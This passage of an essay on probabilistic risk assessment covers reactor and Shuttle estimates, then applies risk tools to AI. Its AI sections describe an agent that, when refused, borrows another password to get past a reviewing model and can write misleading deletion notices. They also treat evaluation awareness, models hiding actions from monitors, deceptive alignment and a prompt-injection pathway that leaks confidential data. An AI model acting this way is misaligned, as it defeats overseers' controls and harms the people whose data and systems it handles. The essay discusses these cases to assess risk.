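Six months later, in March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. The reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to let off pressure but then failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators misread their instruments, believed the system held too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though little radioactivity got out.

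The accident began as a transient, turned into a small leak and became serious through human error, the three contributors the reviewers had named when they complained about the commission's priorities. The team had therefore identified the right type of accident but had not foreseen the details, partly because a different manufacturer had built this reactor. Lewis's group had also said that the estimate might be too high, partly because it gave no credit for people's ability to adapt, but in this accident the operators' adaptations made the situation worse.

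Whether the study got the frequency right is harder to say. The table compares its central estimate with rounded operating totals.

| Record | Reactor-years | Core melts expected at 1 in 20,000 | Core melts observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, up to Three Mile Island | 400 | 0.02 | 1 |
| United States, up to now | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 |
| World, up to now | 20,000 | 1 | 3 accidents, 5 cores |

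The American record alone can't refute the estimate. When a core melted in 1979, the estimate looked much too low, because it implied only a 2% chance of a melted core in the first 400 American reactor-years. But one event is a very small sample, and no American power reactor has melted its core since. Over 5,000 reactor-years, the estimate implies a 22% chance of at least one melted core.

The worldwide record is less reassuring. It includes core melts at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima, and counts that include early prototypes are higher. Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is a rate of about one in 6,700, while five cores is one in 4,000, the pessimistic end of the team's range. If the central estimate were right, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 8%. The five cores are not independent evidence, because one tsunami disabled three of them,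 and the team never examined Chernobyl's type of reactor. The plants have also changed, partly because of these accidents. The central estimate was probably too low by a factor of a few. That is a respectable result given that the team had no melted cores to learn from, but the error was serious for anyone who relied on the summary's comparison with meteorites.

The electricity industry's researchers thought the reviewers had been too harsh. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) cites a report from the industry's research institute, which concluded that the team had perhaps understated its error range, but not necessarily "greatly", the word Lewis's group had used. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* goes further and calls the average estimate most likely 12 times too high. That would put the true rate below 1 in 100,000,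 and the chance of even one melted core in the American record under 5%. The same report calls the error range too small by a factor of 13, so on this point the industry's consultants were at least as critical as Lewis.

### The Space Shuttle

Earlier American rockets made many flights before anyone rode on them. Boyer and colleagues recount that NASA tested the Shuttle's engines and other parts extensively but found it too expensive to test the complete vehicle without people on board, so the first flight, in 1981, carried two astronauts. NASA had stopped calculating such risks after the discouraging Apollo figure and relied instead on long qualitative lists of parts whose failure could kill the crew. It had no full probabilistic assessment of the Shuttle until 1995.

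People at NASA still had informal estimates of the Shuttle's risk. The physicist Richard Feynman asked about them while serving on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident. In his appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose one.

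Some evidence supported the engineers' figure. The officer responsible for public safety at launches had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature design, and that great care might bring it slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials answered that those rockets had carried no people, and that a vehicle built for astronauts must have a probability of success very close to 1. They were treating a safety requirement as evidence that the Shuttle met it.

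NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. If the true risk per flight was 1 in 100, the chance of two or more losses was 39%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was about one in a million.

The engineers were too optimistic as well. In 2011 NASA's safety analysts applied their mature Shuttle model to the vehicle as it had been at each stage of the programme. They put the risk of losing the vehicle at about 1 in 10 per flight for the first flights and about 1 in 90 for the last. These estimates benefit from hindsight, because the analysts knew about the leaking rocket seals that destroyed Challenger and the falling foam that fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. They are still consistent with what happened. At a risk of 1 in 10, the expected number of losses in the 25 flights up to and including Challenger was two or three, and the chance of one or none was 27%.

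The Shuttle's risk fell ninefold during the programme, although its name stayed the same. In the early years, the best available data came from tests of separate parts and from other rockets, and neither could show how the Shuttle's parts would behave together in a cold-weather launch. Several flights had already returned with damaged seals, which was a warning, but managers took the safe landings as proof that the damage was tolerable.

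### An adversary who watches

The Department of Homeland Security finished its first bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006, five years after letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. Its analysts built an event tree with about 17 steps for 28 biological agents. Each path started with a group's decision to attack, followed its choice of agent, target and release method, then covered production and the chance of discovery, and ended with the number of victims. Specialists supplied the probabilities, including those for the terrorists' own choices.

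The National Research Council reviewed the work in 2008 and advised the department to correct the faults before basing decisions on it. The council objected mainly to the branches that represent choices. A terrorist who learns that the government has stockpiled a vaccine can pick a different disease, whereas corrosion weakens a pipe whether or not the backup pump works.

Suppose that an attacker can use agent A, which succeeds 20% of the time, or agent B, which succeeds 15% of the time. Specialists think that he will choose A with a probability of 70%. (All of these numbers are invented.) The tree gives

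0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 18.5%

The government now buys a vaccine that cuts the success rate of A to 2%. If the choice probabilities are left unchanged, the tree gives a risk of 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 5.9%, two thirds lower than before. This overstates the reduction, because an attacker who knows about the vaccine will choose B and succeed 15% of the time. The true reduction is less than a fifth.

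If the attacker chooses route *i* with probability *qᵢ* and that route succeeds with probability *pᵢ*, the event tree computes the overall chance of success as the weighted average Σ *qᵢpᵢ*. An attacker who knows every *pᵢ* and wants only to succeed will choose the route most likely to work, so the chance of success is the largest *pᵢ*, which is never smaller than the average. Real attackers are usually badly informed, so their chance of success will often lie between these two values.

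Barry Ezell and four colleagues defended event trees in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2010. They argued that the defender is uncertain about what a terrorist will choose, and that probability is a proper way to express this uncertainty. They are right, and the chain rule allows it. But the choice probabilities must then be conditional on the defences, so the analyst has to ask the specialists again for every defence the government is considering buying. In the example, the specialists would have to lower the probability of agent A from 70% to nearly zero once the vaccine is public. An analyst who keeps the old figures will overrate the defence.

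### The conditions

The three cases, together with the fields in the previous section, suggest six questions to ask about a multiplicative model of a new technology.

1. Can the analyst list the ways in which things go wrong, or at least all of those that would double the total? Rasmussen's team could make a case for this because every large release had to pass through melted fuel.
2. Do the steps have failure data, or judges who have watched such steps fail many times? Pumps had the first and racetracks have the second. The pressure vessel had neither.
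3. Does the system stay the same between the data and the forecast? The early and late Shuttles did not, and nor did the two reactors and the other 98.
4. Can the analyst model how the steps depend on one another? The mortgage ratings failed here, and so did the figure for the control rods.
5. Does everyone involved leave their behaviour unchanged when they learn about the model or about the defences that it recommends?
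6. Do outcomes come back soon enough to correct the estimates?

A model can fail several of these tests and still be worth building. The reactor study's main result failed the sixth test, and the study did poorly on the first and fourth, yet it led engineers to the check valves. Errors that change the estimates for all the paths by a similar factor don't change their order, so the ranking can still be correct even if the total is wrong.

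Failing the fifth test is worse in this respect, because acting on the ranking can make it wrong. If the government blocks the top-ranked route, the attackers may move to the second.

### Present AI systems

Whether AI meets the conditions depends on the kind of harm. In *misuse*, a person uses an AI system to do damage, for example to break into a bank. In an *accident*, the system does damage that nobody intended while doing its ordinary work, as when an AI agent (a system that acts on a computer by itself) deletes a company's records. In *loss of control*, a system acts against its operators' instructions or outside their supervision, and they cannot easily stop it.

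| Condition | Misuse | Accidents | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures can be listed | Mostly, for familiar crimes | Yes, if the system has narrow permissions | No |
| Steps have failure data | Some | Yes, for frequent errors | Little, and it may mislead |
| System stays the same | No | Long enough to count frequent errors | No |
| Dependence can be modelled | In part | In part, by experiment | Hardly |
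| Nobody adapts | No | Mostly | Doubtful |
| Outcomes return | For common crimes, with AI's part unrecorded | Yes, if companies report them | Not for the catastrophe itself |

**Listing the failures.** It is hard to list all the ways a general-purpose system could fail, because people can ask it to do almost anything. Jackson and colleagues cite a Massachusetts Institute of Technology repository of many AI risks, a lot of which overlap, but a long list does little to ensure that nothing is missing. Rasmussen's team had the help of a bottleneck, a step that every route to harm must pass through, and some AI risks have one too. A group that wants to release a disease must get hold of the organism and grow it, whatever advice it receives from a chatbot. An agent that can read invoices and propose payments, but can't send money, can do financial damage only if a person approves a bad payment.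 The analyst can then list the *harms* without being able to list the reasons the agent might go wrong. Nobody has identified a bottleneck for loss of control that engineers understand as well as they understand melting fuel, and Jackson and colleagues cover only part of that category.

**Data for the steps.** A reactor analyst can look up how often a type of pump fails to start. AI developers have no such records for the parts of a large model, because nobody designed those parts separately. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers fit billions or trillions of numbers to data, which leaves them without a blueprint for predicting what the system will do. The paper adds that the system's behaviour in the laboratory may not carry over to other settings.

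An analyst can still treat the whole system as one component and count how often it fails at a task. This works well for common accidents. If an agent processes 50,000 invoices a day and makes a serious mistake in one out of 2,000, its owner sees about 25 mistakes a day and can soon estimate the error rate accurately. The data on misuse are weaker. Developers have plenty of scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), but Jackson and colleagues regard these as signs that a system *can* do something, not as measures of how often criminals will do it or how much damage will follow. A score for finding software flaws may be a useful input to the step "the attacker finds a flaw", but it gives no information about whether the attacker will pick this victim or whether the bank will notice in time.

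For loss of control, an analyst has to estimate from tests the probability that a system will evade supervision in real use. The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues organised raised the problem of evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. This problem doesn't arise when engineers test a pump. If a model behaves badly in 1 in 10,000 tests, the rate in real use could be the same or very different, and more tests of the same kind won't reduce that uncertainty.

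**Change.** Developers replace their models every few months, and customers connect the same model to new tools in between, whereas a nuclear plant runs for decades. Whether a risk model can still be used depends on how fast the data arrive compared with how fast the system changes. The invoice agent can pass this test for ordinary errors but fail it for disastrous ones. Its owner can measure a new version's ordinary error rate within a day or two. To show that a disastrous error happens less than once in ten million invoices, however, he would need 30 million invoices without one. That takes 600 days, and by then he will probably have changed the model more than once.

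The risk of misuse changes as the model, the criminals and the defenders change. For example, the measured success rate of AI-assisted break-ins to computer systems depends on which security flaws companies had fixed at the time of the measurement.

**Dependence.** Most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues call rarely justified. Checking for dependence is laborious because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of parameters. Five parameters form ten pairs, and ten form 45. Some dependence is easy to see in advance. A model that has become better at writing code will probably help an attacker at several stages of a break-in. If a company uses one copy of a model to do the work and another to check it, an input that fools the first is likely to fool the second.

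For accidents, the company can give both copies the same difficult inputs and count how often they fail together. For loss of control, the safeguards may all fail for the same reason. A system that has learned to hide what it is doing from one monitor will probably do better than average against the next one too. An analyst can draw an arrow between the two monitors' failures on a diagram, but has few observations for estimating how strong the connection is.

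**Adaptation.** Misuse fails this test for the same reason that the bioterrorism assessment did. If one company blocks requests for help with a certain attack, the attacker can rephrase them, go to another company, or download an AI model without the block. A risk model that assumes the attacker will keep using the same method will greatly overestimate how much the block reduces risk. Defenders also respond to attackers, and Jackson and colleagues list such feedback loops among the things that existing methods handle badly.

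Accidents mostly meet the condition that the source of risk doesn't adapt to the safeguards. When an AI agent pays invoices, for example, the errors in those invoices aren't designed to get past it. However, the staff who approve its payments may check less carefully after a month without mistakes, which lowers the probability that they catch an error. Developers can also unintentionally make the data less reliable by training their systems towards the benchmark used in the risk model.

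Loss of control is unusual because the component under study may itself respond to the tests. In the bioterrorism assessment, the adversary was outside the system that the analysts were defending. If an AI system does respond to tests, the analyst has to account for both an adversary that adapts and a component that can fail. How far this applies to present systems is an open question, so "doubtful" is the strongest rating the table can give.

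**Outcomes.** Companies that deploy AI see thousands of small accidents, but the public hears only about those the companies choose to report. Frauds and break-ins are also common, but the records are seldom useful. The usual databases of software vulnerabilities, for example, don't record whether AI played a part in an attack, even when other sources confirm that it did. Uplift, the increase in an attacker's success that is due to AI, is also hard to measure, because an analyst needs to know how attackers do without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect that comparison to disappear as AI becomes an ordinary part of criminals' work. Researchers could then measure uplift only by recruiting people and giving the AI tool to half of them.

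Biological attacks are too rare, with or without AI, for analysts to correct a risk estimate from their outcomes. A catastrophic loss of control would give them at most one chance to do so. Rasmussen's team had a similar problem when it estimated reactor risk in 1975, because it had no core meltdowns to check its estimates against. But it had records of pump failures, a physical argument that it had found the main routes to a meltdown, and machines that did not behave differently when inspected. An analyst of loss of control starts with none of these, and so has less reason to publish a single number than Rasmussen's team did.

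## Choosing among the tools other industries offer

Many of the safety tools that other industries use do not produce a single probability, and some involve no probabilities at all, so they can be useful to an analyst who cannot defend a probability for a whole catastrophe. The international standard IEC 31010 gives general guidance on choosing among them.

The tools can be compared using one example. A software company lets an AI agent delete old test databases to save storage. The agent is not authorized to delete customers' live databases, but its password would let it. A second AI model reviews every command, and an engineer gets a notice of each deletion and has an hour to cancel it. The company wants to know how it could lose a live database.

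### Six tools

| Tool | What the analyst puts in | What comes out | What the analyst assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | A list of parts or steps, and the ways each can fail | A worksheet of failures, often ranked | The system divides into parts that fail one at a time |
| Bow-tie diagram | One unwanted event, its causes, its consequences and the safeguards | A one-page picture of where each safeguard acts | This is the event that matters, and the safeguards work separately |
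| Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | A map of who or what controls what, and on what information | A list of unsafe commands, and rules to prevent them | Accidents come from poor control, even when no part has broken |
| Bayesian network | Causes, effects and conditional probabilities | The probability of any event in the network, updated as evidence arrives | Events without an arrow between them have no direct influence on each other |
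| FAIR | Frequency of attacks, their success rate and the size of losses | A yearly loss in money | The ranges include the worst losses |
| Safety case | A claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence | A written argument that a reviewer can attack | Nothing important lies outside the argument |

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst lists how each part of a machine or step of a process could fail, why, and what would follow. In an extended version, the analyst also ranks each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three ranks into a "risk priority number". The ranks are not probabilities, so their product can misstate how much a risk has changed. If each step up the likelihood scale stands for a tenfold increase, a failure that moves from rank 2 to rank 4 becomes 100 times as frequent,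 but its priority number only doubles.

The worksheet suits the agent's job, which divides into steps such as reading the inventory and picking a database, but it suits the model inside the agent much less. Touzet and colleagues fill in a sample entry for "deceptive alignment", in which training rewards a model for tricking its human reviewers. They rate it catastrophic, extremely hard to detect and "low but non-zero" in likelihood. That likelihood could mean 1 in 50 or 1 in a billion, so any rank would be a guess.

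A bow-tie diagram has the unwanted event in the middle, a fault tree of causes on the left and an event tree of consequences on the right. For the database agent, the reviewing model would go on the left, with the safeguards that prevent the deletion, and the backups on the right, with those that limit the damage. Managers find the diagram easy to follow, but it shows untested safeguards the same way as proven ones. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many safeguards for AI are too new to have a record of working in real use. The analyst should therefore write the evidence for each safeguard beside it.

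In a Bayesian network, arrows run from causes to effects, and each effect has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. The probability of a whole set of events is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | its direct causes) × … × P(xₙ | its direct causes)

This is the chain rule with some of the conditions left out. Leaving one out assumes that it doesn't affect the probability once the remaining conditions are known. Touzet and colleagues call the layout of the arrows a strong assumption that is difficult to validate fully. The number of probabilities needed also doubles with each added yes-or-no cause, so a yes-or-no event with three such causes needs 8 and one with ten needs 1,024.

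FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) expresses cyber risk in money. In its simplest form, 40 attempted attacks a year, a 5% success rate and an average loss of $200,000 per successful attack give an expected loss of $400,000 a year. In practice, the analyst enters a range for each factor, and a computer draws thousands of random combinations to produce a spread of yearly losses. Touzet and colleagues warn that users often assume that the factors are independent and losses are bounded, which can understate losses in the worst years. Suppose 99 in 100 successful attacks cost $100,000 each and the other one costs $10.1 million. The average is still $200,000, but an analyst who caps losses at $1 million gets an average of $109,000 and an expected yearly loss of $218,000 instead of $400,000.

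A safety case breaks its main claim into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each and lists the findings that would defeat it. Anyone who wants to state confidence in the whole argument has to multiply probabilities again. If the argument needs 20 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, it holds with a probability of 0.99²⁰, or 82%. Touzet and colleagues raise the more basic objection that people writing a safety case look for the least evidence that would make the argument credible, so a persuasive case can leave whole routes to an accident unexamined. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, thinks they would do better to try to show that the system is *unsafe*. A safety case can't replace a risk model, though it can use one as part of its evidence.

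### One agent, two tools

Suppose that in one job out of 100, somebody has labelled a live database as a test database. The label can mislead both the agent and the reviewing model, so a Bayesian network needs an arrow from the label to each of them. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| | Wrong label (1% of jobs) | Right label (99% of jobs) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tries to delete a live database | 20% | 0.1% |
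| Reviewing model misses the command | 50% | 2% |
| Engineer fails to cancel in time | 10% | 10% |

The probability of losing a live database in one job is

0.01 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.000102

or about 1 in 9,800. At 10,000 jobs a year, the company should expect to lose about one live database a year.

If the company had tested the agent and the reviewing model separately on random jobs, it would have found that the agent oversteps in 0.3% of jobs and that the reviewer misses 2.5% of forbidden commands. Multiplying those rates by the engineer's 10% gives a loss in about 1 in 135,000 jobs, or about one every 13 years. Both test results would be accurate, but the product would be too low by a factor of 14.

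The company can also use the network to decide what to fix. Wrong labels account for 98% of the risk, so halving their number almost halves the total risk. Buying a reviewing model that never errs on correctly labelled databases would remove only 2% of it.

An analyst using STPA doesn't need any of these percentages. The analyst first maps what controls what. The agent controls the databases through its delete commands, the reviewing model controls the agent by approving or blocking those commands, and the engineer can cancel deletions and change permissions. The analyst then checks each command for four ways it could be unsafe. A controller may fail to give the command when it is necessary, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late.

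The network already includes the deletion of a live database. Considering timing adds a case it lacks, in which a colleague put a test database into live use an hour ago, after the agent read its label, so the label was out of date by the time the agent acted. There is a worse problem with the engineer's cancel command. Because the agent writes the notices, an agent that has mistaken a live database for a test one will report a routine deletion, and the engineer will have no reason to cancel it. The 10% in the table is therefore too low for the jobs that matter most. Finally, when the system refuses a command, the agent might find another password in the company's files and use it, which could bypass the reviewing model even though no component has failed.

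Leaving the borrowed password out of the network amounts to giving it a probability of zero. If the agent lost a live database that way once in 5,000 jobs, the total risk would triple.

The STPA gives the company rules: the database software must write the notices, and the agent must not be able to reach other passwords. It doesn't give frequencies, so the company can't tell which rule to pay for first. An analyst with time for both tools should do the STPA first and then add its findings to the network. STPA also works for misuse. Touzet and colleagues apply it to a company's controls on a released model, where an automated filter approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol and the human override comes too late.

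### PRA for AI

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment try to apply reactor-style risk assessment to general-purpose AI. They built their framework, "PRA for AI", into a spreadsheet that guides assessors through each stage. They chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

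Since nobody can list every harm that a general-purpose system might do, assessors go through the system's features. The taxonomy has four categories:

- *Capabilities* are what the system can do, such as planning.
- *Domain knowledge* is what it knows about risky subjects, such as biochemistry.
- *Affordances* are what it has access to, such as the internet.
- *Impact domains* are where the harm occurs, such as people's health or public infrastructure.

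Each category divides into groups, then single aspects, then clusters of hazards and finally individual hazards. The lowest levels contain only examples, and assessors must add their own. The assessor imagines each aspect at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and looks for harms that become possible. Some come from competence, when the system succeeds at something harmful, and others from incompetence, when it fails at something useful. Deeper assessments also cover pairs of aspects. For example, the database agent's password, an affordance, becomes more dangerous if the agent is also good at finding ways round a refusal.

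The assessor then turns each hazard into a pathway. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of an assistant that looks things up in a company's document store:

1. The assistant can add outside documents to the store (the source aspect).
2. An attacker slips in a document with hidden instructions (the hazard next to it).
3. The assistant processes the document and stores it (an intermediate step).
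4. Later, an ordinary question leads the assistant to retrieve the instructions (the mechanism that carries the risk onwards).
5. The assistant forwards confidential data to an outsider (the hazard next to the harm).
6. People lose their privacy (the impact domain).

Assessors trace pathways forward from the system, as in an event tree, and backward from the harm, as in a fault tree. The fourth element has its own catalogue, which includes how small harms accumulate and how one fault spreads to many organisations that use similar models.

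For each pathway, the assessor chooses one of six bands for severity and one of nine for likelihood. The severity bands start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with rough equivalents for money and other kinds of damage. Most likelihood bands cover a factor of ten, starting with certainty to 1 in 10, then 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. The spreadsheet converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

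The multiplication has not gone away. For misuse, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

If each of the three factors lies between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the product lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, a range three bands wide. Assessors therefore still have to think about the numbers inside the bands.

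Bands discourage false precision, but they also hide real differences. On the figures above, the company has a 64% chance of losing at least one live database in a year. Adding the borrowed password raises this to 95%, but both figures fall in the same likelihood band. The severity scale starts at $10 million, so the loss of a $200,000 database would be too small to include. That is reasonable in a framework for harm to society, but the company would need another tool for its everyday accidents. At the upper end, a scenario with a likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 and a severity between 3.5 million and 500 million deaths has an expected toll of 350 to 500,000 deaths. That range is good enough for deciding what to investigate first, but too wide to determine how much to spend on a safeguard.

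The logic of classical PRA still applies to AI. Assessors divide scenarios into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, search forward from causes and backward from harms, and combine test results with expert judgement. But they have no table of component failure rates to work from, because none exists for a large AI model. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

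The framework also omits the step of adding up scenario risks, which it could have kept from classical PRA. Its report card shows only the highest risk level of any scenario. Ten separate scenarios of 1 in 2,000 each add up to about 1 in 200, which belongs one band higher, yet the report card would look the same with one such scenario as with ten. A second output counts the scenarios in each combination of bands, so a careful reader can see the difference. Teams also adopt the highest estimate that remains after discussion, which pushes the reported risk up instead of down.

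Wisakanto and colleagues accept that teams may not reproduce each other's risk levels, and that it is very hard to validate estimates for events that have never happened. When they published the framework, the spreadsheet was an early version undergoing its first user tests.

### Fixed requirements in five industries

Engineers can also test a system without estimating probabilities. They assume that a particular severe event happens and check whether the system copes, which gives a pass or a fail. Touzet and colleagues call this deterministic analysis. They compared five industries and concluded that all five combine it with probabilistic assessment.

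| Industry | Fixed part | Probabilistic part |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Emergency cooling must protect the core after a large pipe breaks, even if the worst single safety-system failure happens too | PRA of thousands of accident sequences |
| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Ratings of hazards by likelihood and severity |
| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known flaws, and a security version of STPA | FAIR and similar estimates of yearly loss |
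| Finance | Banks must withstand set scenarios, such as a severe recession | The loss that a portfolio should stay below on, say, 95% of days, and the average loss on the other days |
| Submarines | The builder must prove that the hull is watertight and that the boat can recover from flooding | Selective use, for example on fires in new lithium-ion batteries |

Industries differ greatly in how much they rely on probabilities and how much on fixed tests. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme certifies submarines on measurements, tests and records that others can check. It does not accept a PRA as grounds for certification, because nobody can verify one. Banks rely mainly on probabilities and use the set scenarios as a backstop. Aviation kept the engine test but moved towards probabilities between the late 1990s and the 2010s, after regulators recognised that following design rules did not prevent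 accidents caused by a combination of people, procedures and technology.

The pattern is real, but the fixed part is not always a guarantee. A severity score for a software flaw doesn't guarantee anything, and passing a stress test shows only that a bank could survive the particular recession in the test. Even a strict requirement can fail if its assumptions are wrong. Fukushima's operator had designed the plant for a tsunami less than half as high as the one that struck it. Touzet and colleagues go beyond the practice of these industries when they argue that the probability of some AI harms must be zero, a standard that no reactor or aircraft meets.

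### Guarantees from opaque systems

Touzet and colleagues want fixed guarantees against the most serious AI harms, but concede that current systems can't provide them. Engineers can't list every accident to test for when a system can do almost anything. A model may get around a rule that looked secure, and nobody can directly test a catastrophic loss of control. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI that developers can prove safe, and say that better ways to understand how current models work internally could help.

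This objection is right about the model's own behaviour but has less force against guarantees about the model's surroundings. The database company can't prove that its agent will never try to delete a live database, but it can keep test databases on a separate server and give the agent a password that works only there. This limit depends on ordinary access-control software, which engineers can inspect and test. As with the aircraft engine, they assume that the agent has failed in the worst way and check that the live databases survive.

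Such a guarantee must cover every route, including other passwords the agent might find. It doesn't prevent harm from dangerous answers, such as instructions for growing a pathogen, because that harm happens after a person has read them. It also weakens as AI systems get better at finding flaws in the software that confines them. Fixed guarantees are therefore realistic for accidents involving an agent with narrow permissions, but not for many kinds of misuse. For loss of control, they last only as long as the software can confine the system.

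A regulator who demanded them everywhere would in effect forbid many uses of AI, just as the Navy refuses to certify a submarine without the required evidence. That may be right for some harms, but it depends on how much risk society will accept, which the choice of tool can't determine.

### A rule for choosing

An analyst choosing a tool should start from the decision that somebody has to make. If most of a tool's inputs can come from data or from people practised at estimating them, the analyst can use it to produce a number. Otherwise, it is more honest to give a list or a rough ranking.

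- To find out how a system could do harm, use STPA if people, software and models control one another, or FMEA if the job divides into separate steps. An analyst can do both without failure data.
- To check what stands between a known cause and its harm, draw a bow-tie.
- To decide which repair reduces the risk most, use an event tree, or a Bayesian network if several steps share a cause. Use FAIR if the answer has to be in money and past incidents show how large the worst losses are.
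- To compare many possible harms to society with little data, use bands, and count the scenarios as well as reporting the worst.
- To rule out one particular event, set a fixed requirement and test it on the assumption that the model has already failed.
- To justify a decision to people outside the team, write a safety case that uses the results of the other tools.

The database company should start with STPA and then restrict the password. It should build a Bayesian network only when it has enough log data to replace the invented percentages, and by then the remaining risk may be too small to justify modelling.

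## Dividing the outcome into steps

To get a probability from an event tree or a similar tool, an analyst must first decide what the steps are. That choice can largely determine the result before anyone enters a number. People who are unsure whether something will happen tend to give it a middling probability, so the result depends heavily on how many steps are multiplied together. The table shows the product when every step has the same probability.

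| Probability of each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 22% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 34% | 12% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |

A low product can be correct, but dividing a step more finely should not change the result. If an analyst splits a step with a 50% probability into two equally likely parts, each part should get about 71%, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. Giving each part 50% again would wrongly lower the step's probability to 25%.

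Two well-known AI forecasts show how much the result can depend on the number of steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten probabilities and got 0.4% for transformative AI by 2043. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith multiplied six and got about 5% for a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The forecasts are of quite different outcomes, but the typical factor (the geometric mean) is almost the same, 58% with ten steps and 61% with six. Six factors of 58% would give 3.8%, compared with 0.4% for ten. This is what one would expect if forecasters gave middling probabilities to whatever steps they had listed, though it doesn't show that either forecast is wrong.

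### Ten steps to transformative AI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* defines the outcome as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which it takes to mean under $25 an hour. The probability of each step is conditional on the preceding steps having happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AI | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
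| Running the AI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electric power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

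The first five multiply to 1.1%, and the five possible derailments cut that to 0.4%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew that multiplying ten numbers almost guarantees a low result, so they checked their list for parallel paths and made their probabilities conditional. They invited readers to substitute their own numbers and predicted that readers would find it difficult to get above 10%. Getting above 10% with ten steps requires a typical probability of more than 79% per step, so a reader who accepts the list has already accepted much of the conclusion.

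### Quantities that trade off

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, criticized the list itself in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the forecasters had posted their work. He argued that several of the "steps" are quantities that can make up for one another, so the outcome can happen without every one of them reaching a set level.

More computing power makes up for weaker algorithms, so whether researchers have "invented the algorithms" depends on how much computing power will be available. With better algorithms, a task needs fewer chips and less advanced robots. Christiano thought that very capable AI could do physical work with existing robot bodies, while weak AI would need bodies far better than a human's.

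He also doubted that AI must learn faster than humans. People learn most physical skills within ten years, and the forecast covered twenty. Developers can also run tens of thousands of copies of a system and pool what the copies learn. Sanders agreed that learning speed would be no obstacle if the algorithms existed already, but said that algorithms arriving in 2038 would leave only a few years for training. He also thought slow, expensive feedback from the real world would limit what the extra copies could add. His point about 2038 is reasonable, but it means the required learning speed depends on when the algorithms arrive, which is another trade-off that a single yes-or-no step can't represent.

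Christiano compared the forecast to a mistake about normal distributions, the bell-shaped curves of statistics. Take five independent normal variables X₁ to X₅, each with a mean of zero. Their sum also has a normal distribution with a mean of zero, so

P(X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄ + X₅ > 0) = 1/2

The probability that all five are above zero is much lower:

P(all five > 0) = (1/2)⁵ = 1/32

The sum can exceed its mean of zero even when some of the five variables are negative. It is positive about 97% of the time when exactly four of them are positive, and about 72% of the time when exactly three are. A forecaster who treats each variable being positive as a required step gets one-sixteenth of the true probability that the sum is positive.

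Computing costs work the same way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an hour of AI work costs $250,000 and has to fall to $25, a 10,000-fold reduction. Better algorithms and cheaper chips each have a 50% chance of cutting the cost at least 100-fold. A forecaster who requires both to do so gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. But a 1,000-fold saving from algorithms and a 10-fold saving from chips would also be enough. The two savings multiply, so their logarithms add. If each logarithm has an independent normal distribution centred on a 100-fold saving, the true probability is 50%.

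Christiano withdrew part of this criticism after reading the section on costs more carefully. The forecasters had considered AI that needs far less computation than a brain, and had calculated the 16% from a wide range of possible computing needs, so that factor already included some of the trade-off. He then asked what the 60% for algorithms and the 40% for learning stood for, and why the forecasters multiplied by them as well.

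### Sanders's reply

Sanders replied that the ten probabilities were conditional, as the chain rule requires. He said some would have been far lower if they were unconditional, because he expected progress on the early steps to speed up the later ones.

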